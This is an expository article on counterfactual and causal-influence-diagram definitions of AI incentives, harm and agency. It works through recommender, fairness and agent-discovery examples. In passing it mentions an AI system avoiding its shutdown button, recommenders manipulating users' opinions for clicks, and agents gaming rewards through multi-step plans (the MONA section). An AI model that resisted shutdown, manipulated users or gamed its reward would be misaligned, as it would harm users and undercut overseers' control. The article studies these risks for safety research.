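# Counterfactual definitions of incentives and harm in AI safety

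## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Several proposals in AI safety use counterfactuals to define an AI system's incentives, its intentions or the harm it does. They compare what happened with what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a company that runs a feed of recommended posts might reward its algorithm only for the clicks users would have made if the posts had not changed their opinions. A hospital might bar its software from choosing drugs that kill patients who would have lived without them. In both cases, nobody can observe the alternative because it never took place. Nearly all of this work uses a causal model to determine what would have happened, and the model depends on choices by its builder that experiments often cannot check.

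### A small model and three questions about it

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, equations that give each variable's value in terms of others, and noise terms that represent everything the modeller left out. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so once they have values, the equations determine the rest. Pearl developed the framework, and in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) he traces it to models that econometricians wrote in the 1940s and 1950s.

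*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example with three variables, X = a, Y = X + b and Z = X + Y + c, where a, b and c are independent noise terms, each normally distributed with mean zero. The model's graph has arrows from X to Y and from both X and Y to Z. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) compares the equals sign in such equations to assignment in a computer program, so changing Y changes Z but not vice versa.

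If someone observes that Y is 3, the best guess for X rises to 1.5 and the best guess for Z to 4.5, because a high Y is evidence of a high X. If someone instead intervenes to set Y to 3, Y = 3 replaces the equation for Y. Y then carries no information about X, so the average of X returns to 0 and the average of Z is 3. A counterfactual differs from both because it starts from a particular case. For example, if X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2, a counterfactual question is what Z would have been in that same case had Y been 3. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

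1. Infer the noise from what happened. X = 1 requires a = 1, Y = 2 then requires b = 1, and Z = 2 requires c = −1.
2. Change the variable. Delete the equation for Y, write Y = 3, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute with the same noise. X is still 1, and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. The result matches the average under intervention only because a and c happen to cancel here. If Z had been 5 in the actual case, c would have been 2 and the answer would have been 6. Often the observations leave several values of the noise possible. Step 1 then yields a probability for each, and the answer is a probability too.

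Answers to the three kinds of question can support very different decisions. In *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical drug for a population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. On the drug, all the resistant people survive and everyone else dies. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a symptom that only resistant people show. Giving the drug to everyone would leave 25% alive, against 40% if nobody took it, even though survival is 74% among those who take it and 32% among those who do not. The doctors had been choosing their patients well, since only about 2% of the people who died without the drug would have lived with it, and about 89% of those who survived without it would have died on it.

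Step 2 follows Pearl's reading of counterfactuals, which keeps the noise and replaces one equation. Some philosophers prefer a "backtracking" reading, which keeps every equation and supposes that the background conditions were different. In the example, Y = 3 then requires X + b = 3, which can happen in many ways. Raising b to 2 gives Z = 3 as before, raising X to 2 gives Z = 4, and raising both by 0.5 gives Z = 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report psychological findings that people switch between the two readings depending on context. The main AI safety definitions follow Pearl, so a rule in ordinary English and its formal version can differ in meaning even when everyone agrees on the model.

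### Two models that no trial can tell apart

Let A be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, and let N be a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. In the no-effect model, Y = N whether or not the patient is treated. In the flip model, Y = N for an untreated patient and Y = 1 − N for a treated one.

| Coin | No-effect model, untreated | No-effect model, treated | Flip model, untreated | Flip model, treated |
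| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| N = 0 | dies | dies | dies | lives |

A randomised trial comes out the same under both models. Half the patients survive in each arm, however many patients the trial enrols.

The two models disagree about a patient who received the treatment and died. Under the no-effect model, the death implies N = 0. Setting A to 0 and recomputing gives Y = 0, so the patient would have died anyway. Under the flip model, the death implies N = 1, since the treatment reverses the coin. Setting A to 0 then gives Y = 1, so the patient would have lived without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues give an equivalent pair of models (theirs flips the coin for the untreated, which only relabels its sides) and explain that who or what is to blame for the death depends on which model is correct.

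These models are the two ends of a range. With a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, there are only four kinds of patient: those who live either way, those who die either way, those whom the treatment saves and those whom it kills. Let a fraction q live either way. If survival is 50% in both arms, another fraction q must die either way, and the treatment must save a fraction ½ − q and kill an equal fraction. The trial does not determine q. For a treated patient who died, the chance of having lived without treatment is 1 − 2q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes such families of models in general. The models in a family make the same predictions for every observation and every intervention, but differ in how often a change of treatment would have changed the outcome. Trials in which survival differs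 between the arms can put narrower bounds on this chance, and the bounds are sometimes useful.

Knowing the causal graph does not single out one model, because every model in the range except the no-effect model has the same graph, with an arrow from A to Y. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives the general result. When the noise terms are independent, the graph and the observed data together determine the effects of every intervention, but not how a person's outcome under one action is related to the same person's outcome under another.

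The coin example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, there is another that matches all its experimental results but differs on some counterfactual. ("Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception.) Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that statistical evidence could not verify any assumption strong enough to let experiments determine counterfactual probabilities in general.

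It seems too strong to call such statements fundamentally unscientific, as Dawid and some other critics do. When people know the mechanism in detail, as they sometimes do in physics or molecular biology, they can compute the counterfactual directly. In a simulator, a programmer can replay an episode with the same random numbers and a different action. But the result applies only to that simulator, and another one with identical survival rates could give the opposite result.

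### Counterfactuals inside counterfactuals

Some safety proposals need a more elaborate hypothetical called a nested counterfactual, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under another hypothetical change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender with three variables: the post that the algorithm shows, the user's opinion, and the user's clicks. The post affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. To isolate the effect through opinion, Everitt and colleagues ask how much the user would click on the default post if they held the opinion that some other post would have produced. The answer is found by computing the opinion under the other post, then computing the clicks given that opinion and the default post, with the same noise throughout. Everitt and colleagues use this nested counterfactual to define an incentive in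 a causal influence diagram, a graph with marked nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards.

Nested counterfactuals can give odd results. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Suppose the baseline (the alternative against which one compares an action) is "no drug". The drug's direct effect is then the effect of giving it while holding aspirin at its level without the drug, which is none. The patient does not recover under these conditions, so the direct effect is zero.

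If, in addition, aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, then withholding the drug while giving the aspirin it would have prompted does not help. The effect through aspirin is therefore also zero, even though the drug and the aspirin together cure the patient. The result changes if the baseline is a patient on the drug. Taking the drug away while leaving the aspirin at the level it had with the drug undoes the cure, so the direct effect is now the entire effect. Pearl's formulas allow for this, since the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total when the equations are linear, and here they are not linear.

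A path-specific effect extends the method to any chosen set of arrows. Variables respond to the new action along the chosen arrows, while the equations receive baseline values along all others. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, illustrate this with a trial of job-search workshops meant to reduce depressive symptoms in unemployed people. A workshop might help by raising confidence, by leading to a job, by raising confidence that then leads to a job, or in some other way. To isolate the path from workshop to job to symptoms that bypasses confidence, one keeps confidence as it would have been without the workshop, lets the workshop change only the person's chance of a job, and asks what the symptoms would then have been.

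The trial randomly assigned 1,801 people but could not measure this effect, because nobody can both attend a workshop and stay away. The size of the effect depends on whether the people whose job prospects improve most are also those whose mood a job improves most, and no trial can be used to determine whether they are. Researchers therefore assume that whether someone gets a job in one hypothetical world is independent of how their mood would respond to a job in another. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that structural causal models with independent noise already include this assumption, which makes it easy to overlook.

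Even that is not enough for some paths, such as the one that runs from workshop to confidence to mood and bypasses the job. To isolate the effect along this path, we have to give confidence its with-workshop value where it feeds into mood and its without-workshop value where it feeds into employment. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that effects of this kind are generally not identified without stronger assumptions. A quantity is identified when every model consistent with the available data and the stated assumptions gives it the same value.

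### What the modeller has to choose

Every definition of this kind involves choosing which variables the model contains, which arrows join them, how the noise works, which baseline to compare with, which causal paths count, and whose utility measures the result.

The choice of variables can matter even in simple cases. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. A model with variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle treats Suzy and Billy alike. Distinguishing them requires another variable for whose rock hit. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but hold that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations correctly represent the effects of interventions. Trial results can't always identify those equations, though. In the coin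 example, the no-effect model and the flip model both fit the results. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats Halpern and Hitchcock's view that constructing a good model is "more of an art than a science". The choice of arrows matters too, since a model of a recommender with no arrow from posts to opinions rules out manipulation by assumption.

Baselines and paths look more like policy decisions than discoverable facts. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo to assess the harm it did, and comparing a doctor's decision with standard clinical policy to assess negligence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, have the designer supply both a default action and the set of arrows along which effects count towards the agent's objective. Utility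 is a separate input. Richens and colleagues score outcomes by the preferences of the person affected, so an agent that pursues some other goal, unaware of those preferences, can still do harm by that measure.

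## How a causal diagram defines an agent's incentives

The designers of a recommender system usually know which quantities affect which, but not by how much. Everitt and colleagues showed that this knowledge is enough to answer some questions about an optimal agent, such as whether it could gain clicks by changing users' opinions. Their tool is the influence diagram, which decision analysts developed to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used it to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise a given objective.

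### Decisions and rewards in a causal graph

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. In the recommender from the previous section, the post is a decision node D, the user's opinion is a structure node O, and clicks are a utility node U. Arrows run from D to O, from O to U, and directly from D to U.

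A structural causal influence model adds to the diagram an equation for every node except the decisions, and a probability distribution for the noise. The agent supplies the missing equations by adopting a policy, a rule that picks a decision for each possible observation. The result is then an ordinary structural causal model, so one can calculate counterfactuals in the usual three steps. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total utility.

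Everitt and colleagues define each incentive for a particular model, but models with different equations can share the same diagram. For each incentive, they also give a test that uses only the diagram. They prove that the tests are sound, meaning that a negative result rules out the incentive in every model with that diagram, and complete, meaning that a positive result guarantees the incentive in at least one. A positive result therefore doesn't show that a particular model has the incentive. The proofs cover diagrams with a single decision.

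### Value of information

A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a game in which a player wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the value of seeing it is 0.5.

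The graphical test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision. It then treats the decision and the agent's other observations as known, and checks for a route along which the variable still carries information about a utility that the decision affects. The route can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable in the middle of a route blocks it, unless the arrows on both sides point into that variable. In that case, the variable blocks the route only if it and everything downstream of it are unknown. The test does not apply to variables that the decision affects, since an agent can't observe the result of a choice before making it.

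In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He can see the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has come. In the causal diagram, an open path connects the forecast to the greenness of the grass through the weather. Because the newspaper has no such path, he can ignore it and still decide optimally, whatever equations relate the variables.

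### Response incentives and fairness

A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, there is some case in which forcing X to a different value would change the decision. The policy stays fixed, so the agent cannot plan for the intervention. Unlike value of information, a response incentive depends on how X affects what the agent actually observes. Mr Jones never sees the day's weather in advance, but he responds to it because it affects the forecast, which he acts on.

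To apply the test, we first delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that fails the test for value of information. We then look for a directed path from X to the decision in the remaining diagram.

Designers want some response incentives and not others. An AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but a response incentive on the button doesn't specify whether the system will shut down or get out of the button's reach. In fairness problems, any response to a sensitive attribute is a concern.

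Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that uses a program to predict new students' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school students attend, which affects their education and, in turn, their grades. Gender affects none of these. Kusner and others proposed in 2017 that a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if, for a person about whom the program has observed certain facts, changing that attribute would not change the probability of any decision.

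According to the theorem that links the two ideas, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. This is expected, because both definitions concern a decision that changes when the attribute does. The theorem lets designers check for unfairness with the graphical test. In the grade example, gender adds no information about grades once the high school is known, so the test removes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The arrow from high school stays, which leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

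A badly built predictor could still treat men and women differently, since gender is one of its inputs. Kusner's own graphical test flags any attribute upstream of the decision, so it flags both race and gender. The test for response incentives identifies the unfairness that rewarding accuracy can encourage. By this test, hiding the high school from the program would remedy the problem, because no response incentive on race or gender would then be possible. The predictions would be less accurate, though, if schools really do affect grades.

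The results are reversed for value of information. When the program can see a student's school, learning the student's race would not help it, so race has no value of information, even though optimal predictions may respond to race. When the school is hidden, knowing race can help, but the program has no way to respond to it.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, proposed combining the two tests, so that a system has an incentive to be unfair only if the attribute passes both. Its example is a program that predicts car accidents from marital status and address, in a population where race affects address. Under the combined rule, this program has no incentive to be unfair, because race adds nothing to the prediction once the address is available. The same would be true of the grade predictor, even in models where every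 optimal policy is counterfactually unfair to some students because of their race. One can defend that result by arguing that an address or a school is a reasonable basis for a prediction, but this is an objection to counterfactual fairness as a standard. The 2021 paper omits the combined rule.

### Value of control, and why it was not enough

A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. In the coin game, a player who could make the coin land heads would win every time, so control of the coin is worth 0.5. The test is to delete the same uninformative arrows as before and look for a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

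In the first version of the theory, posted in 2019, Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg defined an agent's incentives as value of control and value of information, which they called intervention and observation incentives. Carey and colleagues pointed out that, under these definitions, an agent can have an incentive to control or observe something even when it has no way to do so. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not bring this about. A pilot would have an observation incentive on the altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. Likewise, the player in the coin game has value of control over the coin, which no guess can affect, and a recommender has value of control over the opinions that users held before they saw any posts.

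The 2020 version replaced both concepts with response incentives and control incentives. The 2021 paper renamed the latter instrumental control incentives and brought back the two older concepts under their traditional names. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which publishes much of this research, lists the 2019 and 2020 versions as superseded. The definition of the control incentive changed very little. The 2020 version required each optimal policy to satisfy the condition after some observation, which could differ from policy to policy, while the 2021 version requires all optimal policies to satisfy it after the same observation.

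### Instrumental control incentives

Let o be what the agent has observed, and let X_d be the value that X would take under some decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of following the optimal policy. The left-hand side keeps the policy and the noise but gives X the value it would have had under d. This is the nested counterfactual from the previous section. *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains it using two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

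The graphical test is whether a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through or ends at X. In the recommender, the path from post to opinion to clicks meets this condition, so an incentive to influence opinions is possible. Determining whether it exists requires numbers. Suppose posts are either calm or heated, and heated posts always change the user's opinion while calm ones never do.

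| Post | Opinion | Expected clicks | Does this happen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | Unchanged | 0.4 | Yes |
| Heated | Changed | 0.7 | Yes |
| Heated | Unchanged | 0.3 | Never |

The only optimal policy is to show heated posts, which earn 0.7. Let d be the calm post. Showing d would leave the user's opinion unchanged, so the left-hand side of the formula is the number of clicks a heated post would get from a user with an unchanged opinion, which is 0.3. This differs from 0.7, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

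In the table, switching from calm to heated posts gains 0.3 clicks overall. The switch would lose 0.1 clicks if opinions stayed fixed, but the change in opinions adds 0.4. If posts had no effect on opinions, this recommender would show calm posts.

The result depends on the row for heated posts shown to users whose opinions stayed the same. This combination never occurs in the recommender's logs, so the 0.3 has to come from the model or from an experiment that somehow holds opinions fixed. Changing the 0.3 to 0.7 would remove the incentive without changing the logs.

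A variable can have no value of control even when the agent has this incentive. Suppose a calm post shown to a user with a changed opinion would earn 0.5. Even with complete control over opinions, the agent could then earn at most 0.7, which it already gets, so opinion has no value of control. On the diagram, any variable that passes the test for instrumental control also passes the test for value of control. But within a particular model, either can be present without the other.

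An instrumental control incentive doesn't necessarily mean that the agent will manipulate anyone. The formula contains "≠" rather than "<", so it tests whether influence through X would change the agent's utility in either direction. Suppose heated posts earned only 0.35 even after changing opinions. The optimal policy would then show calm posts and leave opinions alone. But the incentive on opinion would remain, because a calm post would earn 0.5 from a user whose opinion had changed, rather than 0.4. Definitions of intention, by contrast, are meant to identify the influence that explains the agent's choice.

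### Side effects, strength and imperfect agents

If clicks didn't depend on opinions, and heated posts were simply more popular, the recommender would still show them and opinions would still change. But the change would be a side effect, so there would be no instrumental control incentive. Carey notes that this could happen with persuasive videos that users preferred even before their preferences changed. To cover such cases, Carey defines an "impact incentive". The modeller chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of X, and a threshold. An impact incentive exists if every optimal policy puts X, in expectation, further than the threshold from where the baseline policy would have put it. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, it therefore depends on the choice of baseline. The graphical test requires only that X and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision,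 so every variable that passes the test for instrumental control also passes this one, and often others do too.

The graphical tests also don't show how strong an incentive is. In the table, the effect through opinion is 0.4 clicks, but the same diagram fits a model in which it is a millionth of a click. Carey says that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the diagram allows one, and suggests it might be possible to prove that one almost always does, as in a similar result about statistical dependence. Such a proof would not help a designer much, since the incentive's size is usually what matters in practice. Measuring the size requires comparing outcomes under contradictory interventions, and Carey thinks this will take either untestable independence assumptions or new definitions.

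Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a recommender with no incentive to influence users' political opinions might have an incentive to influence their mood, and end up choosing the same posts it would have chosen to influence their opinions. Everitt and colleagues still listed proxies as an open problem in the later essay.

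All four concepts refer to optimal policies, but real systems are rarely optimal. The same essay lists computational constraints, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment as other influences on behaviour. Even a badly trained agent gains no utility through X if no path from its decision to its utility runs through X, because the proof that it has no instrumental control incentive in this case holds for any policy. The test for response incentives covers only optimal policies, so a badly trained grade predictor may well respond to gender even if it has no incentive to.

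The tests also assume the arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often know the arrows, because many follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. This argument seems more convincing for the arrow from clicks to reward than for the one from posts to opinions.

### Several decisions and several agents

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9-9. If the agent has set the first dial to 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second dial, because any other digit lowers its utility from 1 to 0. If it has set the first dial to 8, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

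Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it exists under every optimal policy, some optimal policy, every policy or some policy. The incentive on the second dial exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy. The original test can still rule incentives out. If we treat all the other decisions as chance events and the test finds no incentive, none of the four versions exists. Treating the agent's whole plan as a single decision is simpler, but then we can no longer tell which step an incentive belongs to.

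*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies an older idea, strategic reliance, to these models. Decision A relies on decision B if changing only the policy at B can change which policies are optimal at A. In the lock, the choice for the second dial relies on the choice for the first, because 9 is the only good second digit after a 9, while every second digit is equally good after an 8. A graphical test can rule out reliance between two decisions, which makes it easier to find optimal policies.

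In 2022, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt found a complete test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions, if the agent forgets only things that no longer matter to its later choices. Carey's thesis takes some steps towards a test for agents that forget useful things, but the general problem remained open.

A lone agent can't lose by learning something, because it can always ignore it. But in a game, an opponent who knows that the agent is better informed may play more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes how multi-agent influence diagrams handle this by modelling the adversary's choices as its own decisions, whereas an ordinary influence diagram treats them as part of the environment. Multi-agent influence diagrams are the basis of causal games, which Hammond and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine causal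 and game-theoretic reasoning.

The essay by Everitt, Fox and colleagues gives an example from reinforcement learning in which the single-agent test is misleading. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the score, and the state of the world is not on the path from action to score, so the test shows no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic learns to predict the actual reward, which depends on the state, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state.

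### Recent uses

Researchers still use the diagrams to state safety problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Practical applications are rarer. Carey counted only a handful by 2024 and attributed this partly to how much causal knowledge they require.

*MONA* (2025) applies the test for instrumental control to a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which is meant to stop agents from gaming their reward through multi-step plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action affects the next state, each state affects the one after it, and there is a reward at every step. Paths therefore run from an action through all later states to all later rewards, and the test flags all of these states and rewards. An agent trained with MONA optimises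 only the immediate reward and an approval score for its current action, so the test flags only the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

*MONA* states in a theorem that the ordinary agent "has" a control incentive on all those later states and rewards, but the test shows only that such incentives are possible. In some environments, an action has no lasting effects to exploit. The result for the MONA agent is stronger because it holds in every environment that fits the diagram. But the MONA agent, like the actor in an actor-critic system, may still act as if it cared about the future, because its overseer can approve of actions for their expected long-term consequences.

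## How the choice of variables and arrows changes the incentives found

The recommender's incentive on opinion in the earlier table depends on an entry that nobody has observed, the 0.3 clicks that a heated post would earn from a user whose opinion had not changed. Raising that entry to 0.7 would remove the incentive without changing the logs or the results of a randomised trial comparing calm posts with heated ones.

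The same behaviour has a different explanation under each figure. If the figure is 0.3, below the 0.4 for calm posts, heated posts get more clicks only because they change opinions. If it is 0.7, people like heated posts anyway, and the change in opinion is a side effect. Any figure other than exactly 0.7 gives an incentive, although at 0.69 it would be only a hundredth of a click.

An experimenter can easily hold the opinions of simulated users fixed. With real people, the experimenter might show a rebuttal alongside each post to keep the post from changing their opinions, but the rebuttal could also affect whether they click.

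### When control over opinions is not enough

Sometimes even complete control over users' opinions would not settle whether a recommender has an incentive on opinion. Suppose half of all users are bold, half are cautious, and nobody records which. Each user is for or against some policy. Nobody clicks on calm posts, and people click on a heated post only if their opinion suits their temperament (for if bold, against if cautious). Heated posts always produce the opinion that suits the user, so the recommender shows only heated posts and everyone clicks. Whether it has an incentive on opinion depends on what opinions users would have had after a calm post. The table gives two possibilities, named after the two models of the coin example.

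| Temperament | Opinion after a heated post | After a calm post, no-effect model | After a calm post, flip model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | For | For | Against |
| Cautious | Against | Against | For |

In both models, half the users favour the policy after either kind of post. If an experimenter shows everyone a heated post and makes everyone favour the policy, half of them click in both models. Every other experiment on posts, opinions and clicks also gives the same result in both. But in the flip model, users shown a heated post would never click if they held the opinions a calm post would have given them, so the recommender has an incentive on opinion. It has none in the no-effect model, because posts don't affect opinions there. Recording each user's temperament would settle which model is right, because a trial could then show whether calm posts turn bold users against the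 policy.

### Two diagrams that fit the same data

Everitt and colleagues give a simpler example in an appendix, and Carey supplies equations for it. An agent sets D to 0 or 1, and a variable X copies D. One diagram has an arrow from X to the utility U, with U = X + D. The other lacks this arrow, and U = 2D. Since X always equals D, the two models give the same joint distribution of D, X and U under every policy.

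The optimal decision is D = 1 with or without the arrow, and it gives a utility of 2. To test for an instrumental control incentive on X, we keep D = 1 but give X the value it would have had under D = 0. With the arrow, utility falls to 1, so the incentive exists. Without the arrow, utility stays at 2, so there is no incentive. Everitt and colleagues add that X also has positive value of control if the arrow is present. This holds only if X can take values above 1, since otherwise the agent already gets the most utility it can.

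The appendix has a second pair of diagrams, which differ only in the direction of one arrow. In the first, Y is a fair coin flip, X copies Y, and the agent sees X before making a decision D. Its utility is U = X + D. Reversing the arrow, so that X is the coin flip and Y copies it, leaves the joint distribution the same under every policy. But an agent that controlled Y could raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 2 in the first model and would gain nothing in the reversed one.

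Both diagrams in each pair are acceptable under a weaker notion of causality from the 1990s, which constrains little beyond the effects of the decision. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to match the causal structure of the environment, so that the incentives are well defined. But records of the agent's behaviour won't show which diagram meets this requirement. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

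The coin model also shows that a diagram can allow an incentive that the model itself lacks. The original diagram allows a response incentive on Y because Y affects X, and the agent observes X, which affects its utility. But with U = X + D, the best decision is 1 whatever the agent observes. The incentive exists only under other equations, such as ones that reward the agent for matching X.

### Omitting, splitting and merging variables

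If a modeller leaves opinion out of the recommender's diagram and draws only an arrow from post to clicks, the diagram is incomplete but still correct. The test for instrumental control then flags clicks alone, because it can only flag variables in the diagram. If the modeller adds a node for the user's attention between post and clicks, the test also flags attention. More detailed diagrams therefore tend to show more possible incentives for the same system.

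Omitting a variable between the decision and the utility does not change this test's results for the other variables, provided the modeller draws arrows to bridge the gap. Omitting a common cause can lead to more serious errors. In the example of Mr Jones and his lawn, he could ignore whether his newspaper had come, according to the test for value of information. But if storms both delay the newspaper and water the lawn, a missing newspaper is a reason not to water. A diagram without the storm would wrongly rule this out. The test for instrumental control is less sensitive to omitted common causes because it relies only on directed paths from the decision.

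Merging variables can hide incentives that cancel. Suppose heated posts gain 0.1 clicks directly, gain another 0.2 by making users angry, and lose 0.2 by making them distrustful. The recommender chooses heated posts and has an instrumental control incentive on both anger and distrust, since removing either effect would change its clicks. If the modeller merges the two into one variable, "state of mind", the effects cancel and the incentive disappears. The graphical test still flags the merged variable, because a path runs through it.

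Some variables cannot be merged. If the recommender sees users' opinions before choosing a post, and the post then changes those opinions, a single node for opinion would have one arrow into the decision and another back from it. Influence diagrams do not allow such loops, so the modeller has to use separate nodes for earlier and later opinions.

### Finding the agents by experiment

In all these examples, the modeller has also decided which part of the system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying the agent by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

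Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, a mouse with time to learn will start choosing left.

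To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair every variable with a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Take each pair of variables or mechanisms in turn. Hold everything else fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds.
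2. Where one mechanism responds to another, cut variables off from their effects to find out why. If the mouse's position had no effect on getting the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means. Getting the cheese has no later effects in the model to cut off, so a mouse that adapts to the cheese's location must value getting it for its own sake. The mouse would stop adapting to either if its choice no longer affected where it went, so its choice adapts for the sake of later effects.
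3. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism adapts for the sake of later effects, and as a utility if a decision adapts to it for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that these links connect belong to the same agent.

This kind of experiment could also fill in the unobserved entry in the recommender's table. Suppose an experimenter could stop posts from changing opinions and then retrain the recommender. If the entry is 0.3, the recommender would switch to calm posts, which earn 0.4. If the entry is 0.7, it would keep showing heated posts.

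Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and every agent must respond optimally to each change. Agents must also break ties consistently, only decisions may adapt for the sake of later effects, and each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group separate from every other agent's. These conditions are most realistic in a simulator. With a real recommender, an experimenter would have to change how people form opinions.

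The results also depend on how much of the system the modeller includes. If a heater began to cool the room, its thermostat would keep working the same way, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, though the process that trained it is.

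Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. All three models are reasonable, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables. Carey adds that the results depend on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms.

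The procedure also wrongly merges separate agents that share a goal. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer. Both receive the same utility, so the procedure treats them as one agent.

### A diagram with two meanings

Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, use mechanisms to criticise an example from an earlier paper on incentives by Everitt and colleagues. That paper proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from a user's original opinions. In its diagram, no path runs from posts through changed opinions to this reward, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the changed opinions.

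But companies commonly train click predictors on past behaviour, including that of users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. If people reacted to posts differently, the training data would differ, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how posts influence people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence. A predictor trained to avoid this problem would have the same diagram.

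Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictor must not include the effects of earlier posts, so they probably intended the safer version. But they gave this warning in the text, and the graphical test uses only the diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that modellers can trust the graphical analysis only when no mechanisms other than the agents' decision rules respond to changes elsewhere. This condition often fails when one component learns from data that another helped to produce.

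### When one system predicts and another optimises

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection. Suppose one system, the predictor, predicts the results of possible actions, and another, the optimiser, chooses the action with the best prediction. Together, they steer the world towards outcomes that the predictor rates highly. But the optimiser's reward is the prediction and the predictor's reward is accuracy, so analysing either one alone can miss the incentive to influence the world.

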